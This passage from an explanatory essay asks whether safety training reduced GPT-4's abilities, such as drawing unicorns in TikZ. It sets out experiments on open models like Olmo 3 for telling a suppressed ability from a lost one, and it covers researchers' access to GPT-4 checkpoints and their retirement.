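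That differs from the March version's 84% in the later edition because the two teams used different composites. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, which removes about 95% of the composites in that range. The March version could evidently recognize many easy composites by reasoning in steps, but not the hard ones. So it was more capable than the reply suggested, though less capable than the 84% suggests.

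The June version also answered 5% of 100 sensitive questions directly, down from 21%, and Chen and colleagues thought that OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer. The refusals and the mathematics scores changed in the same update, which does not show that the safety work damaged GPT-4's mathematics, though someone who saw only those two results could easily conclude that it had. Worse unicorns and more safety work also reportedly arrived in the same releases, and that timing does not show that one caused the other either.

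Even so, software that ran GPT-4's code exactly as returned would have stopped working after the change, and users who relied on its written steps got worse answers. In lecture slides, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) summarized their finding by saying that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the same capability.

### How to tell whether an ability is gone

Narayanan and Kapoor's reply also suggests that abilities should generally survive post-training, because models acquire them in pretraining and later training mostly affects whether they show them. OpenAI's *GPT-4* reports an example of later training bringing out an ability. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at separating facts from popular misconceptions, but much better after RLHF. But post-training can also damage abilities, so researchers have to test for a loss in each case.

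The easiest test is to vary the prompt. If a safety branch draws crude unicorns, researchers can ask it for more detail, list the parts in the prompt, or ask it to plan the coordinates first. They should try the same number of prompts on the control, choose the best prompt for each branch using practice objects, and then compare the branches on new objects. Trying twenty prompts on the safety branch and only one on the control could hide a real loss.

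A stronger test adds worked examples to the prompt. Three good TikZ drawings of other animals would show the model how much detail to include and how to lay out the code, but not where a unicorn's horn goes. If the safety branch then draws as well as the control does with the same examples, it still has the ability. If it draws worse, that is weaker evidence that the ability is lost, because an untried prompt might have worked.

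If prompts don't help, researchers can briefly retrain both branches on harmless drawing tasks that include no unicorns. A branch whose ability is only suppressed should catch up with the control after only a few examples. But it could also improve quickly because the task is easy to learn, so the researchers need a comparison model that draws as badly as the safety branch but never had the ability, such as a checkpoint from early in training. Suppose the safety branch and this model both start at 40%. If 50 examples raise the safety branch to 60% and the comparison model to only 43%, the safety branch had probably kept most of the skill. If both reach 60%, the safety branch's improvement is little evidence that it kept the skill.

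Retraining can also weaken the safety training. Latif and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary training with no harmful intent made models less safe. After retraining, researchers should therefore check how often the model still refuses harmful requests. If the drawings recover and the refusals remain, safety and drawing ability can coexist in that model.

The possible results would mean different things:

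| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| All branches, including the control, get worse than the starting checkpoint by the same amount | Further training harms drawing, with or without safety data |
| Safety branches match the control | Safety training has no effect large enough for the test to detect |
| Safety branches do worse, but better prompts or examples close the gap | Safety training changed what the model does by default |
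| Only brief retraining closes the gap, and the comparison model learns more slowly | Safety training suppressed an ability that the model largely kept |
| Safety branches relearn no faster than the comparison model | Safety training probably destroyed the ability |
| Drawing gets worse but algebra and translation don't | The loss is specific and doesn't show lower general intelligence |

If two branches each draw 97 unicorns and both succeed 60% of the time, a moderate loss is still possible, because the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points either way. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 740 drawings per branch.

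### What outsiders can run today

Olmo 3 is the most suitable model for this experiment because the Allen Institute for AI released the checkpoints from every stage, the training data and the code (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Researchers can start from the base model or from a checkpoint partway through post-training, remove the safety examples from the published data, and train the branches themselves. The models have 7 or 32 billion parameters. Post-training the larger one took about nine days on a large cluster, including repeated runs to find good settings, but training a short branch of the smaller one should take far less computing.

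Ettinger and colleagues also name Marin and Apertus as projects that publish their data and intermediate stages. Many other "open" models come only as finished checkpoints. Researchers can give those more safety training, as most of the studies in the last section did, but they can't remove the developer's.

Olmo 3 doesn't seem to have a successor yet. Ai2's news from April to August 2026 mentions none, and in October Ai2 released new training code, Olmo-core 3, without a new model of this kind. Tulu 3, whose stages Zhang and colleagues compared, is another possible starting point. DR Tulu (November 2025), the later release listed in Ai2's *Latest research*, is less suitable because it trains agents to do long research tasks. Even a fully open project may not release everything. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* notes that Ai2's imitation run for OLMo 2 started from a checkpoint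 that isn't public.

GPT-4 is much harder to study. Chen and colleagues compared two versions, both from its release or later, and OpenAI has been retiring them. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the March 2023 version on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June version, along with customers' retrained copies of GPT-4, for shutdown on 23 October. By mid-November, OpenAI no longer listed GPT-4 among its upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that the shutdown went ahead. Some customers may be able to arrange continued access to a retired model, but only to a version from after the safety training.

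OpenAI recruited more than 50 experts to look for risks and gave some of them early versions of GPT-4. The forum post *Impressions from base GPT-4* describes access to the base model as granted "very selectively for research purposes", and one person who replied was still waiting for permission to share its outputs. No early checkpoint appears to be generally available now. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* lists snapshots from training among the kinds of access that outside researchers may need, and finds that limited access prevents some research.

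### What only OpenAI's records could show

An experiment on Olmo 3 could show whether safety data can make a model worse at drawing, how the damage grows with the amount of safety data, and whether it comes from refusals, short replies or something else. It couldn't show that the same thing happened to GPT-4, which had different training data and a different mix of training methods. If safety training had no effect on drawing in several open models, Bubeck's explanation would become less likely, but OpenAI could still have used a more damaging procedure. A large effect would make the explanation plausible but wouldn't prove it.

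Even access to both the early and final versions of GPT-4 wouldn't be enough to test the claim. According to its system card, OpenAI had trained GPT-4-early to follow instructions with minimal safety measures, and had trained GPT-4-launch further for both helpfulness and harmlessness. If GPT-4-launch drew worse unicorns, either kind of training could be responsible.

OpenAI's records could help test Bubeck's explanation. The company built automated tests to compare checkpoints on harmful content during training, so it should have had safety scores for many of them. It would need to match those scores with the versions it sent to Microsoft and the data it added between them. The explanation would gain real support if the drawings got worse just after a large addition of safety data and nothing else changed. It would be much weaker if the drawings got worse while the safety scores stayed flat.

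If OpenAI still has the checkpoints, it could improve on a search of its records by making a few hundred drawings with each version and having people rate them blind. It could then train two branches from the version with the best drawings, one on the original data and one with harmless filler in place of the safety examples. Comparing the branches would test the effect of safety training on GPT-4 itself.

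A more modest check might not need OpenAI's help. If Bubeck's team saved GPT-4's unicorn drawings with the dates, prompts and settings, independent raters could score them without knowing which version made each one. This could show whether the drawings got worse, but it wouldn't identify the cause.
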